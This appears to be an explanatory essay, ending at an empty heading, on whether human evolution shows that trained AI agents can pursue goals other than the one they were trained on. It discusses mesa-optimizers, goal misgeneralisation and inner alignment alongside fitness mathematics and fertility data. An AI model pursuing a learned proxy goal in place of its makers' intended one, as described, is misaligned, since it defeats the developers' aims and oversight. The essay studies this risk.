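# Why humans do not fill the world with copies of themselves: what evolution selects for, what evolved agents want, and what this implies for designed agents

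## What does the argument say, and where does it come from?

Through natural selection, heritable traits that help their bearers reproduce become more common over generations. This process shaped humans as it shaped every other species, yet very few people try to leave as many descendants as they can. Sperm banks in the United States pay donors, so a man they accept can earn money by fathering children he will never have to support. Most men never ask about donating, though many of them will work long evenings for a promotion or spend years trying to become known for something.

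Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (a group that studies the risks of advanced AI), describe the puzzle in the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, on a page about why an AI might pursue something other than the goal it was trained to pursue. They write that when sperm and egg banks gave people the chance to have hundreds of offspring, hardly anyone got excited. People didn't queue to donate, although they queue around the block for a new video game.

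The puzzle interests writers on AI because it may have implications for designed agents, meaning artificial agents whose makers intend them to pursue some goal. Evolution selected for traits that helped our ancestors reproduce, but humans mostly want other things. If training an AI works in a similar way, an agent that developers train towards one goal may end up with another. How good that inference is depends on the details of both evolution and AI training.

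### What natural selection favours

Selection works through differences in fitness, the expected number of copies that a heritable variant leaves in the next generation. LibreTexts' *One-Locus Models of Selection*, a chapter of an online genetics textbook, begins with the simplest case: a species that reproduces without sex, in which every individual carries one of two variants. One line of algebra then gives the change from one generation to the next:

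p′ = p · w / w̄

Here p is the variant's current share of the population, w is its fitness, w̄ ("w-bar") is the population's average fitness, and p′ is the variant's share one generation later. The variant's share grows if its fitness is above average and shrinks if it is below.

Suppose ten individuals carry variant A and leave three offspring each, while ten others carry variant B and leave four. The average fitness is 3.5, so B's share rises from 50% to 0.5 × 4 / 3.5, or about 57%. The average fitness then rises because more of the population carries B, and the same calculation applies to the next generation.

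| Generation | Carriers of A | Carriers of B | Share of B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 | 50% |
| 1 | 30 | 40 | 57% |
| 2 | 90 | 160 | 64% |
| 4 | 810 | 2,560 | 76% |
| 7 | 21,870 | 163,840 | 88% |

After sixteen generations, B makes up 99% of the population. Variant A keeps growing throughout, more than two-thousandfold in the first seven generations, but in those seven generations its share falls from half of the population to less than an eighth. Real populations run out of food long before growing that much, but a famine that kills the same fraction of both groups doesn't change their shares, because fitness affects the shares only through the ratio between the two variants' fitnesses. This is why biologists usually measure fitness relative to rival variants.

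The process can be very fast. LibreTexts describes a macaque that was infected with a laboratory strain of immunodeficiency virus and received an antiviral drug twelve weeks later. In week 13 a drug-resistance mutation was still too rare to detect, and by week 20 the whole virus population carried it.

The formula has no term for what an individual wants. A variant can raise w by making its bearer fond of babies, keener on sex, or better at fighting off infections, and the calculation is the same in each case.

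Counting an individual's own offspring leaves something out, because relatives carry copies of the same variants. The biologist W. D. Hamilton worked out in 1964 how to include them. Inclusive fitness is fitness counted through an individual's own offspring plus its effects on relatives' offspring, weighted by relatedness. Hamilton's rule gives the condition under which selection favours a trait that makes its bearer help a relative at its own expense:

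r b > c

Here c is the number of offspring the helper forgoes, b is the number of extra offspring the relative has, and r is their relatedness. For full siblings r is one half, because a sibling has an even chance of having inherited the same copy of a variant from the same parent. Say a woman gives up having one child, and her help allows her sister to raise three more. Then rb is 1.5 and c is 1, so a variant that inclines people to this kind of help will spread. If her sister raises only one more child, rb is 0.5 and the variant becomes less common. A childless aunt may therefore do quite well by the standard of selection, and a small family is not enough to show that someone has done badly.

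### How developers train an AI

Current AI systems are neural networks, programs whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable values called weights. AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025) explains without mathematics how they are trained. The weights start out random, so the first outputs are useless. A training program gives the network an input, compares its output with the correct answer, and adjusts each weight slightly, according to whether that weight made the correct answer more or less likely. It repeats this billions of times, usually calculating the adjustments by gradient descent. When there is no correct answer, the program uses a score instead, such as a point for getting out of a maze or a human rater's approval.

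A network trained on a score does not necessarily want a high score. The training program uses the score only to change the network's weights. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) illustrates this with a bottle cap. The cap keeps water in the bottle because a person searched through possible designs for one that would, but the cap itself is not searching for anything. Similarly, training gives an ordinary image classifier a low error rate, but the classifier generally contains nothing that aims for one.

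Some networks may also carry out a search of their own, going through possible plans and ranking them by some standard. That standard would be the network's learned goal. It is whatever standard happened to produce good scores during training, and nobody writes it down. Once training stops, the network's behaviour depends on that standard and no longer on the score.

Hubinger and colleagues imagine an agent trained in mazes where every door happens to be red. The agent receives a reward of 1 for reaching a door and 0 otherwise. "Reach a door" and "reach something red" earn the same reward in these mazes, so the reward does not favour either goal. The agent is then placed in a maze with blue doors and some red objects that are not doors. It may go to a door, or it may go just as skilfully to a red object, because redness was a proxy for doors, meaning that it was correlated with the selection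 criterion during training but not identical to it. Later papers call this second outcome goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent that behaved as intended in training competently pursues an unintended goal.

Training could also produce an agent that wants the score itself, if the agent learned what the score was and how to raise it. But the existence of the score does not show that the agent wants it.

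### The argument in four steps

With the two processes side by side, the argument is short.

1. Evolution selects for reproduction: it keeps the heritable variants that leave the most copies.
2. Humans, whom evolution produced, do not pursue reproduction as such.
3. AI training resembles evolution in the relevant respect: a criterion outside the agent decides what the process keeps, and the agent does not automatically adopt that criterion as its goal.
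4. So a trained agent need not pursue its specified goal, the goal that its makers intend it to have.

The words "as such" in the second premise matter because plenty of people want children, and some want many. In *Deceptively Aligned Mesa-Optimizers* (2022), on his blog Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander says he wants children himself but thinks this weakens the argument very little. His reasons are that he likes children and feels some moral obligation about it. A fitness-maximiser, an agent that chose each action by how much it would spread its genes, would want to donate to hundreds of sperm banks, and he does not.

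Yudkowsky and Soares tried to measure this with an informal poll. It asked whether people would pay a "shady superbeing" one dollar to put one of their chromosomes into each of a million children born next year, with the parents' consent. More than 1,500 people answered, and about 49% refused. At a price of $10,000, only 30% accepted. The If Anyone Builds It supplement equates the offer to having 21,739 children, dividing a million by the 46 chromosomes in a human cell. But a child gets only 23 chromosomes from each parent, so the genetic equivalent is about 43,500 children, which makes the refusals even stranger. Yudkowsky and Soares advise against taking the poll too seriously. Yudkowsky's Twitter followers are an odd sample, some may have distrusted the superbeing, and some may have accepted out of altruism. The poll is weak evidence, and about half of the respondents said yes, but it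 counts against the idea that people generally value spreading their genes and merely lack cheap opportunities.

Specialists disagree most about the third premise, because gradient descent adjusts a network's weights directly whereas evolution works through births and deaths. The human case also covers only part of the gap between what a designer intends and what an agent does. An AI can go wrong because the score it is trained on poorly expresses what its makers wanted, which Hubinger and colleagues call a failure of outer alignment. It can also learn a goal that differs from the score, which they call a failure of inner alignment. Evolution had no designer with intentions, so the comparison with humans applies only to inner alignment.

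The conclusion is only that an agent produced by selection need not pursue the selection criterion, so one clear case of an agent that pursues something else is enough to support it. The stronger claim that an agent will not pursue the criterion also requires that many different sets of motives would score well in training and that few of them match the intended goal. Yudkowsky and Soares add this. In their example, an AI trained to paint a barn red might have acquired a liking for smooth arm movements, approving looks or bright colours, and most likely has some mixture. Any of these gets the barn painted, but they lead to quite different behaviour once the agent is cleverer or has more control over its surroundings. The human example alone cannot establish how many candidate motives there are or how far training favours the intended one, because these depend on the training.

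People who accept all four steps still draw different conclusions from them:

- Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that trained agents will want something else, which may have as little to do with human welfare as the sweetener sucralose, which contains no energy, has to do with the calories that made a taste for sugar useful.
- Alexander's wish for a few children suggests a milder reading, on which trained agents will share their specified goal in part.
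- In a later essay, Astral Codex Ten's *Willpower, Human and Machine*, Alexander argues that trained agents may not be single-minded: training may install reflexes first and a planner on top of them later, so that for a while AIs suffer from weakness of will as humans do.
- It is also possible to conclude that designed agents will lack the hunger for power that humans evolved, because they have no ancestors who competed for rank and mates.

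### From the selfish gene to superintelligence

The idea began in biology. Richard Dawkins's *The Selfish Gene* (1976) brought the gene-centred view of evolution to a wide public. Dawkins described organisms as machines that genes build to propagate themselves, and he ended the book by insisting that people can rebel against their genes. The book therefore already distinguished between what spreads genes and what people want, though Dawkins was writing about humans and other animals, not designed agents.

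The anthropologist John Tooby and the psychologist Leda Cosmides based a principle of method on the gap in a chapter of *The Adapted Mind* (1992), which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Evolutionary Psychology* calls a landmark volume. They held that organisms are adaptation-executers, meaning that they act on drives and habits that spread their ancestors' genes, whether or not these still do so. On this view, a psychologist who wants to explain why a woman salts her eggs should ask what mechanism makes people like salt and how it helped people in the environment where it evolved, rather than how salting her eggs raises her fitness.

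Yudkowsky used their phrase as the title of a 2007 essay, *Adaptation-Executers, Not Fitness-Maximizers*, and explained it through taste buds. Fifty thousand years ago sugar and fat were scarce, and people who enjoyed them ate better and left more children. Today the same taste buds lead people to eat ice cream and to overeat. This is a mismatch, meaning that the environment has changed since a drive evolved and the drive no longer has its old effect. Yudkowsky stresses that the history that produced a taste bud is not stored inside it. Likewise, a screwdriver contains no record of its designer's intention and will not reshape itself to fit the wrong kind of screw. The essay does not discuss AI.

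Hubinger and colleagues made the connection to machine learning explicit in 2019. They called the training process a base optimizer and any searching agent it produces a mesa-optimizer ("mesa" being Greek for below). In their illustration, evolution is the base optimizer and the human brain is the mesa-optimizer. In a footnote, they describe the comparison as an "evocative analogy" and, to some extent, an existence proof, and warn that it would not survive intense scrutiny.

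Yudkowsky and Soares use evolution, which served as an existence proof in 2019, as part of an argument about what is likely. According to AI Frontiers, their 2025 book argues that developers will "almost certainly fail" to give AIs drives that stay aligned with human well-being outside the training environment. They introduce this claim with evolution as a cautionary tale, and they also cite the behaviour of actual AI models as evidence.

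In *Genetic fitness is a measure of selection strength, not the selection target*, Kaj Sotala states the argument in much the same form to dispute it. He calls the premise that evolution optimised humans for inclusive fitness a technically incorrect verbal shorthand, and the premise that humans failed to pursue it misleading at the least. In his alternative title, he says that evolution suggests "robust rather than fragile generalization" of alignment, the opposite of the usual conclusion.

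## Does evolution have a goal that humans could fail to share?

Sotala disputes the first premise, that evolution selects for reproduction. In *Genetic fitness is a measure of selection strength, not the selection target*, he argues that evolution selects for particular traits, such as a coat colour or a fondness for children. Fitness is a number biologists calculate to describe how strongly selection favours a trait. If he is right, it is misleading to say that humans strayed from the goal of maximising fitness, because maximising fitness was never one of the selected traits.

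### Breeding pale moths

Sotala imagines a breeder who likes pale moths. A single gene controls their colour, and it comes in two variants (alleles), light and dark. Each moth has two copies of the gene. The breeder looks over 100 moths and lets those that seem pale enough reproduce: all those with two light alleles, three quarters of those with one of each, and half of those with two dark alleles.

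| Alleles | Moths | Moths that breed |
|---|---|---|
| Two light | 36 | 36 |
| One of each | 48 | 36 |
| Two dark | 16 | 8 |

The 100 moths have 120 light alleles and 80 dark ones, so the light allele starts with a share of 0.60. The 80 moths that breed have 108 light alleles and 52 dark ones, so the light allele's share in the next generation is 0.675. If each breeding moth contributes a hundred eggs or sperm, the original 120 light alleles leave 5,400 copies and the original 80 dark ones leave 2,600. The light allele's fitness is therefore 45 and the dark allele's is 32.5. The average fitness across all 200 alleles is 40, so the formula for selection gives 0.60 × 45 / 40 = 0.675, the same result as the count.

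The breeder was selecting for lightness, and the two fitnesses measure how strongly he favoured it. If he had preferred dark moths, the dark allele would have had the higher fitness. Whatever a breeder selects for has the highest fitness by definition, so it would be odd to say he was selecting for fitness. The arithmetic is the same when birds do the selecting.

Sotala adds that natural selection keeps changing direction. England's peppered moths were mostly pale until factory soot blackened some cities. Dark moths became common there because they were better camouflaged, and when the pollution cleared, pale moths took over again. Calling both changes "selection for fitness" makes opposite pressures sound like one. He thinks AI training differs because developers can keep their criterion fixed.

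A commenter on the post replied that the two kinds of moth differ in what determines their fitness. The breeder chooses a colour, perhaps at random, and his choice determines how fit each moth is. Nobody chose a colour for the wild moths. Dark moths spread in sooty cities because birds overlooked them, and pale moths spread later for the same reason. The description "whatever helps moths survive and reproduce" covers both changes and would help someone predict the next one, which a list of past colours would not.

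I think this reply is right that fitness is a useful summary of what selection favours. But Sotala is right that evolution built particular traits into animals. He accepts a version of the usual argument for particular motives. Selection favoured humans who cared about their offspring, and most parents put a lot of thought into keeping their children alive.

### Total numbers or relative frequency?

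Jacob Cannell thinks humans have done superbly by the standard of evolutionary fitness. In *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)* (2023), he measures fitness roughly by the total number of copies of a species' genes. If a typical species of great ape scores 1, he puts humans above 10,000. He calls human evolution a case of alignment success because a powerful new kind of mind appeared and its genes became far more numerous. Failure would have been a species that became too intelligent to reproduce and died out. If that were common, he argues, archaeologists should have found the ruins of cities built by dinosaurs or elephants.

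His critics object that selection favours variants that increase their share of the gene pool, not total numbers. The pseudonymous writer TekhneMakre illustrates the difference with two imaginary genes. Gene A makes its carriers reproduce slightly more, but each copy also makes every member of the species reproduce slightly less. Gene B has the opposite effects.

Suppose everyone leaves one offspring when nobody carries A. Carriers always leave 0.1 more offspring than non-carriers, and as A spreads through the species, the number of offspring everyone leaves gradually falls by 0.2.

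| Share carrying A | Offspring per carrier | Offspring per non-carrier | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost 0% | 1.1 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 50% | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.95 |
| Almost 100% | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.9 |

Carriers of A do better than non-carriers in every row, so A spreads until everyone has it. By then the population is shrinking by a tenth every generation. Gene B disappears, even though a species in which everyone carried B would grow by a tenth every generation.

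Sotala gives an example from an evolution textbook in which some fruit bushes evolve trunks and shade their neighbours. While trees are rare, they gain more from the extra light and water than they lose by growing trunks. Once all the plants are trees, they shade one another, and each produces less fruit than the bushes did.

Cannell replies that A may fail in the long run because it is so successful. Groups and species also multiply and die out, so selection among them can work against genes like A, and organisms have defences against genetic parasites. Another commenter on his post points out that if success is measured by a gene's share of the population, a gene carried by all ten survivors would get a perfect score even if it had cut the population from a million to ten.

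This is a problem only if we assume evolution has a sensible goal. TekhneMakre replies to Cannell that nearly all the selection that shaped humans took place within the gene pool and very little between species. The critics have the stronger biological argument here, because a species' population can shrink while the formula for selection holds exactly.

Part of the dispute is about what counts as success. Cannell says in the comments that by success he means only avoiding extinction or something close to it, and that a future with a few million humans would still be a partial success. His critics ask how many more copies of their genes people could leave if they tried, so humanity can meet his standard and still fall short of theirs.

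The two sides continued the argument in a dialogue, *Are humans misaligned with evolution?* (2023). Cannell says it makes no difference to evolution whether somebody dies young or decides against children, since either way the genes aren't passed on. TekhneMakre replies that the difference shows what the person was trying to do. TekhneMakre also doubts that the population boom reveals much about human goals, because people developed technology for many reasons and their numbers grew as a result. Cannell's figures do show that agents with other motives can leave a great many copies of their genes, but not that those agents wanted to.

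### What counts as a copy?

Counting copies also requires deciding what is being copied. In *A lot of people want kids*, another page of their book's supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares imagine a treatment that replaces all the DNA in a person's cells with different molecular machinery. The patient becomes immune to every illness and lives longer, with no personality change or harmful side effects. They expect many parents would be thrilled for their children to have it, and almost everyone would eventually accept it. They conclude that people like having children and families but don't care about propagating DNA.

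*The Evolution Argument Sucks* (2026) objects that selection never favoured DNA molecules as such. The word "gene" can mean a stretch of DNA (a molecular gene) or a unit of heredity, whatever it is made of (a Mendelian gene). If selection favoured sheer numbers of molecules, animals should carry spare copies of their genome in every cell, since DNA takes few resources to make. They don't, and human red blood cells even get rid of their nuclei. The exceptions, such as viruses and transposable elements, lie somewhere between a unit of inheritance and a molecule that simply copies itself.

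The red blood cells show that counting all DNA molecules is the wrong measure, but they don't rule out counting the DNA that parents pass to their offspring, because the DNA in a blood cell was never going to reach the next generation. Traits and DNA have been inherited together for almost the whole history of life, so that history can't show which of them selection favoured. A commenter on Cannell's post makes this point by listing several criteria that fit the history of evolution equally well: copies in literal DNA, copies in DNA or accurate simulations of it, and copies in anything that does the same job as DNA. This is the red doors problem again, now applied to the criterion itself. A future without DNA would score zero by the first criterion but might score very highly by the last.

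Yudkowsky and Soares also don't say whether the new machinery in their thought experiment stores the same hereditary information and passes it on. If it does, the parents have lost nothing on the Mendelian reading, but if it stores something else, their family line of inherited traits ends with the treatment.

*The Evolution Argument Sucks* also claims that humans are somewhat aligned with selection, since most people want a future with many people similar to themselves. That may be true, but wanting many similar people is far from wanting as many as possible. Most men don't donate sperm, even though a donor's children inherit his traits as well as his DNA. In the dialogue with Cannell, TekhneMakre reports feeling revulsion at the idea of a humanity made up entirely of copies of TekhneMakre, even though that would be a complete success whether measured by traits or by DNA.

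### Organisms as maximising agents

Biologists often write as if organisms were trying to maximise their fitness. In *Agents and Goals in Evolution* (2018), the philosopher Samir Okasha calls this agential thinking and asks whether it is more than anthropomorphism. In a review of the book, Robert A. Wilson highlights Okasha's distinction between two kinds of agential thinking. Biologists may treat something that evolved as an agent, such as a cactus that "uses" its spines to keep herbivores away, or they may treat natural selection itself as an agent with a purpose. Okasha thinks that treating organisms as agents is often justified, but that treating selection as an agent often leads to confusion.

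The case for a purpose in selection would be stronger if selection reliably raised a population's average fitness. R. A. Fisher's "fundamental theorem" of 1930 seems to promise this. In a version for separate generations, which the philosopher Jonathan Birch sets out in *Natural selection and the maximization of fitness*, the theorem reads:

Δ_F W̄ = σ²_A / W̄

W̄ is average fitness, and σ²_A is the additive genetic variance, roughly the part of the variation in fitness that comes from adding up the separate effects of alleles. A variance can't be negative, so the change on the left can't be negative either.

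The theorem holds exactly for the breeder's moths. If fitness is a moth's chance of breeding, it is 1 for moths with two light alleles, 0.75 for those with one and 0.5 for those with none, and the average is 0.80. Each light allele adds 0.25, so the additive variance is 2 × 0.6 × 0.4 × 0.25² = 0.03. Dividing by 0.80 gives a predicted rise of 0.0375. If the breeding moths mate at random, the average in the next generation is 0.8375, as predicted.

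But Δ_F is only part of the change in average fitness. It is the change that would occur if each allele's average effect stayed the same, but selection can alter those effects by making some alleles more common. Fisher's formula gives a rise for gene A because carriers outdo non-carriers, even though actual average fitness falls as A spreads. Birch concludes that the theorem is mathematically sound but doesn't show that selection pushes populations towards higher average fitness. In *Wright’s Adaptive Landscape, Fisher’s Fundamental Theorem*, Okasha likewise calls it misleading to treat natural selection as a process of goal-directed choice.

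The claim about individual organisms is easier to defend. In *Inclusive fitness is an indispensable approximation for understanding organismal design*, Samuel Levin and Grafen (2019) argue that organisms act as if they were maximising inclusive fitness. They accept that this has no general mathematical proof. It holds when the effects of helping add up, but becomes unclear when they don't. For example, if two hunters together catch more than twice as much as one, it isn't obvious which of them should get the credit for the extra meat. They defend the approximation because field biologists can use it to work out what to measure, such as how many eggs a bird should lay or how much food a cub should leave for its sibling. Gardner (2019) adds, in a comment on Okasha, that people reason much better about a problem when they can think of it in terms of agents with goals.

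Biologists still disagree about which quantity organisms appear to maximise. Fromhage and Jennions proposed "folk inclusive fitness", which adds the costs and benefits an individual receives from its social partners. In *Inclusive fitness and folk inclusive fitness*, Wild and West (2026) reject the proposal, partly because it can count the same offspring twice. If a woman's help allows her sister to raise three more children, those children count towards the helper's inclusive fitness, so they can't also count towards the sister's.

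None of these biologists claims that animals want inclusive fitness. A cactus can act as if it were maximising something without wanting anything. Birch notes that theory supports the approximation, even as a description of behaviour, only if a trait has evolved in the same environment for long enough and the genetics allow the best form of the trait to spread. Sickle-cell anaemia is a case where the genetics prevent this. Selection keeps the sickle-cell allele in the population because one copy protects against malaria, even though two copies cause the disease and two healthy carriers can therefore have a sick child.

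### The premise without a purpose

By the end of the dialogue, TekhneMakre has stopped describing humans as misaligned with evolution's "utility function", a ranking of outcomes by how good they are. Evolution doesn't plan ahead or prefer one distant future to another. TekhneMakre compares it to a program that searches for fast chip layouts, which has a criterion for keeping designs but no preferences about what happens in the world. Cannell disagrees, because he thinks any process that reliably pushes the world in some direction has a utility function in a general sense.

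TekhneMakre instead proposes the term "selection-misaligned" for cases where a process selects strongly for one thing and produces an agent that pursues another. The first premise can then be restated as a claim about the past: in the populations humans descend from, selection kept the heritable variants that left more copies than their rivals. This version treats fitness as a summary of many changing pressures, so it is consistent with Sotala's moth example. It also measures success by relative frequency, and it doesn't depend on DNA because it is about heritable variants in general.

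Even *The Evolution Argument Sucks* accepts that an agent produced by selection can have goals other than doing as well as possible by the selection criterion, and that humans seem to be an example. It objects to the much stronger conclusions about AI that people draw from this.

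## Do people have fewer children than would best spread their genes?

The second premise is that humans do not pursue reproduction as such. Most people have fewer children than they could, but that doesn't show the premise is true, because having as many children as possible can be a bad way to spread genes. A couple who stop at three may end up with more grandchildren than a couple who have ten and can't feed them. If small families leave the most descendants, low birth rates are no evidence for the premise. Evolutionary researchers have argued for about forty years over whether small families do.

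### How many children could a person have?

Moulay Ismael, who became emperor of Morocco in 1672, is the usual example of the upper limit on the number of children a man can father. He is listed in the Guinness Book of Records as having had 888. Dominique Busnot, a French diplomat who visited in 1704, reported that after 32 years on the throne he had 600 sons by four wives and 500 concubines. Oberzaucher and Grammer (2014), in *The Case of Moulay Ismael*, estimate that 600 sons imply about 1,171 children in all. They wrote a computer simulation to check whether one man could father that many.

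The simulation gives each of the 504 women a random day in her cycle and calculates her chance of conceiving each time the emperor sleeps with her. A woman who conceives leaves the pool for 18 months of pregnancy and breastfeeding. Oberzaucher and Grammer ran it with three published models of how the chance of conception varies over the cycle. After allowing for religious taboos, miscarriages and child deaths, they found that the emperor needed to have sex between 0.83 and 1.63 times a day, depending on the model, for 32 years.

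If he had sex exactly once a day, only the most generous model yields a total of 1,171 children. That model relies on unusual data, from soldiers' wives whose husbands visited briefly between postings in the world wars and from pregnancies after rape. The simulation shows that Busnot's figure is physically possible, but it can't confirm that Busnot counted correctly.

Even this man doesn't seem to have been trying to maximise his descendants. Busnot reported that midwives suffocated the concubines' daughters at birth, which would mean that nearly half of the 1,171 children never had a chance to reproduce. The harem was also far larger than he needed to maximise births, since in the simulation the number of children stopped rising at between 65 and 110 women. Oberzaucher and Grammer suggest that the emperor may have kept the others to stop rival men from having children with them.

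Many births did not always mean many survivors. Historians credit Fath-Ali Shah, a nineteenth-century king of Persia, with 260 children, but according to *The offspring sex ratio at birth* only 101 of them were alive when he died.

A man today can father hundreds of children without a harem by donating sperm. In 2023 a Dutch court ordered a donor to stop after he had fathered at least 550 children in several countries. A woman can have far fewer. If each birth takes up 18 months, as in the simulation, she has time for about 17 children in 25 fertile years, not counting twins.

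Hardly anyone comes close to these limits. The United Nations estimated in 2024 that women worldwide would have about 2.3 children each at current rates, and South Korea's rate that year was about 0.75. A population needs about 2.1 children per woman to replace itself when few children die young.

Soares proposes a thought experiment that tests what people want, regardless of how many children they have. In it, someone offers to kill you now and replace you with an entity made from the same atoms, which will spread your genes as effectively as those atoms can. A fitness-maximiser would consider this about the best offer it could ever get, but Soares expects people to find it abhorrent.

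Someone might refuse simply because they don't want to die. Soares says he would happily accept if the replacement pursued what he values on reflection, so he is objecting to the goal. Many people would probably refuse that offer too, and we learn less from their refusal of the first one about whether they object to its goal.

He also describes a milder offer in which nobody dies. You would lose your enjoyment of beautiful scenery and gain a mechanism that is better at finding safe places with plenty of food, which is what the enjoyment was originally useful for. If the change made you less attractive to partners, you would also get just enough extra attractiveness to make up for it. Your genes would do at least as well as before, but most people would presumably still want to keep the enjoyment.

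### Why laying fewer eggs can leave more chicks

The ornithologist David Lack proposed in the 1940s that selection adjusts the number of eggs in a clutch to the largest number of young that the parents can, on average, find enough food for, so producing more offspring isn't always better. Lawson and Borgerhoff Mulder (2016) describe his argument and its later history in *The offspring quantity–quality trade-off and human fertility variation*. Earlier ornithologists thought that birds with high death rates laid more eggs because the species needed them. Lack replied that selection acts on individuals, so birds that raise fewer young than they could soon lose out to birds that raise more.

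Suppose food is limited and each chick in a brood of n survives with probability 1 − 0.1n. The expected number of survivors is then n × (1 − 0.1n).

| Eggs | Chance that each chick survives | Expected survivors |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| 3 | 0.7 | 2.1 |
| 5 | 0.5 | 2.5 |
| 7 | 0.3 | 2.1 |
| 9 | 0.1 | 0.9 |

Selection favours five eggs here. A bird that lays nine leaves no more survivors than a bird that lays one. A fitness-maximiser would choose five, so stopping at five when it could have laid nine does not show that a bird cares about something besides reproduction. Biologists call an imaginary creature that always reproduces at the maximum rate a "Darwinian demon". Mace points out in *When not to have another baby* that such a creature would not succeed in the real world.

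Lack's idea is easy to test because many birds will feed chicks moved from another nest. If parents already have the best number of chicks, adding or removing some should leave them with fewer survivors. Some experiments have had this result, but in others the enlarged broods had the most survivors, which suggests that the birds had been laying too few eggs.

Lack had left out the effect of brood size on the parent's own survival. Kestrels with enlarged broods raise more young that season, but the extra work makes them less likely to survive to the next. In the example above, suppose that a parent that lays n eggs has a 0.7 − 0.05n chance of living to breed again. With five eggs a season, it breeds for about 1.8 seasons on average and leaves about 4.5 survivors in its lifetime. With four eggs, it leaves only 2.4 survivors per season instead of 2.5, but it breeds for two seasons on average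 and leaves 4.8 in its lifetime. Laying four eggs is now the better strategy, even though it produces fewer survivors in any single season.

People have one baby at a time over many years, and they care for each one much longer than a kestrel cares for its chicks. Human parents probably face a similar trade-off between how many children they have and how well each child does.

### Large families before modern birth control

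The trade-off exists in humans, but it is weaker than Lack's argument might suggest. Closely spaced births endanger babies, as Blurton Jones found among the !Kung, hunter-gatherers of southern Africa, where a mother usually stops breastfeeding one child when she becomes pregnant with the next. But later studies of hunter-gatherer groups did not find the expected lower survival among children of women who had more births.

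Lawson and Borgerhoff Mulder report that in farming populations, children in large families die more often. But the women with the most births ended up with fewer surviving children in only one study. In all the others, additional births still added surviving children, although the gain sometimes shrank with each birth. Most women in these populations were therefore comparable to the table's cases of three or four eggs, not seven.

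These comparisons could understate or overstate how much being in a large family harms a child. Rich parents can afford more children and can also feed each of them better, which hides the harm. Parents who lose a baby often have another to replace it, so child deaths cause extra births, and it looks as though the extra births caused the deaths. Researchers can't settle this by moving babies between families at random, as ornithologists do with chicks.

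Surviving children also have to find partners and reproduce. *When fecundity does not equal fitness* (Gillespie, Russell and Lummaa, 2008) found evidence of a trade-off between the number of offspring and their quality in three generations of families from eighteenth- and nineteenth-century Finnish church registers. Where families pass on land or livestock, brothers compete for the inheritance. In rural Ethiopia, men with several older brothers had smaller farms and lower reproductive success. Siblings made little difference in families whose land the government had redistributed, so inheritance was probably the cause.

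Lawson and Borgerhoff Mulder find that parents in such societies usually dealt with the problem by favouring some children over others, for example by leaving the farm to the eldest son, rather than by having fewer children. They conclude that, apart from the spacing of births, there is little evidence that people limited their families in a way that maximised fitness before the modern fall in birth rates. A woman's fertility depended more on whether she had enough food and energy to sustain a pregnancy, and on when she married.

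### Do small modern families pay off later?

Birth rates then fell from more than five children per mother to fewer than three, in what demographers call the first demographic transition. *Maternal Risk of Breeding Failure Remained Low throughout the Demographic Transitions* dates the start of this fall in most of Europe to the later nineteenth century. The fall was puzzling because living standards were rising, and animals usually have more young when food is plentiful. Vining drew biologists' attention to the problem in 1986, observing that high-status families in these societies did not turn their greater resources into more offspring (Liu and Lummaa 2013).

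Having fewer children may leave parents with more descendants in the long run. Parents with two children can give each of them a better education and a larger inheritance, and perhaps the grandchildren and great-grandchildren benefit enough to have larger families themselves. *The Reproductive Ecology of Industrial Societies, Part I* notes that many early studies modelled whether low fertility could have this effect, rather than looking at what people actually did.

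The later benefit of having fewer children would have to be large. If one couple has two children, another has four, and all their descendants reproduce at the same rate, the second couple will have twice as many descendants in every generation. To catch up in three more generations, the first couple's descendants would each need to have 26% more children than the second couple's in every generation, because 1.26³ is about 2.

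In 1995, Hillard Kaplan and colleagues tested whether men in Albuquerque, New Mexico, who had fewer children gave those children a reproductive advantage large enough to make up for their smaller number. They found no such advantage. Mueller reached a similar conclusion in 2001 with data on American military personnel and German physicians. But both studies followed families only as far as the grandchildren, and neither used a sample typical of a whole population.

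*Low fertility increases descendant socioeconomic position but reduces long-term fitness* (Goodman, Koupil and Lawson, 2012) used much better data, on 13,672 people born at Uppsala University Hospital in Sweden between 1915 and 1929. The researchers used Swedish registers to trace nearly all of these people and find their registered descendants up to the end of 2009. By then almost all the grandchildren had been born, and some families had great-great-grandchildren.

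People from families with one or two children did better at school than those from families with seven or more, by about a third of a standard deviation. They were also more likely to go to university and had higher incomes. Some of this advantage persisted among their grandchildren. It was greatest in families that were already well off, perhaps because welfare states pay for basic schooling, while rich parents pay for extras such as private tuition and have to divide that money among their children.

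None of this led to more descendants. To measure long-term fitness, Goodman and colleagues estimated how many more children each living descendant would have, weighted that number by their relatedness to the original person, and added up the results. Suppose a woman has a daughter who can expect one more child and a grandson who can expect 1.8. The daughter's relatedness is one half and the grandson's is one quarter, so the woman's score is 0.5 × 1 + 0.25 × 1.8 = 0.95.

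People with more children had higher scores, with a correlation of 0.84. A person without children has no descendants to count, so some correlation is inevitable, and the shape of the relationship is more informative. In Sweden, scores rose in a nearly straight line with the number of children, without levelling off even among the largest families. This was true for people from both richer and poorer backgrounds. If moderate-sized families were best, the scores would have risen and then fallen, as they do in Lack's example. The cohort had 1.7 children on average, and Goodman and colleagues conclude that the best number was far higher.

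Richer families also tended to have their children later, and by 2009 this had left them with fewer descendants in the youngest generation. Having children later need not put them at a disadvantage in the long run, because when each generation is smaller than the last, a family line shrinks faster if its generations are shorter. A line that shrinks by a tenth per generation loses about 34% of its members in a century with four generations, but only 27% in a century with three.

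The study covers one part of one country and has no genetic data. People from large families may also have inherited or learned a wish for large families, so we can't infer from it exactly what would have happened if a given couple had had two more children. The fitness scores also assume that Swedish birth and death rates will stay as they were in 2009. Still, for small families to spread more genes in the long run, their descendants would have to be unusually fertile, and in the Swedish data, people with at least six siblings had somewhat higher fitness scores than people with one sibling or none.

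Colleran (2016), in *The cultural evolution of fertility decline*, reports no evidence so far that the advantages of small families eventually produce more descendants. Researchers can always say that the payoff will come later, and Colleran asks how many generations they are supposed to wait. Even in mathematical models, it has been very hard to create conditions in which families with few, late children outlast families with many, early ones. The multigenerational evidence favours the view that modern families are too small to maximise fitness, though *Ultimate Context of the Termination of Parental Investment*, a 2025 review, still presents both this view and the alternative as possible.

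### Why did birth rates fall?

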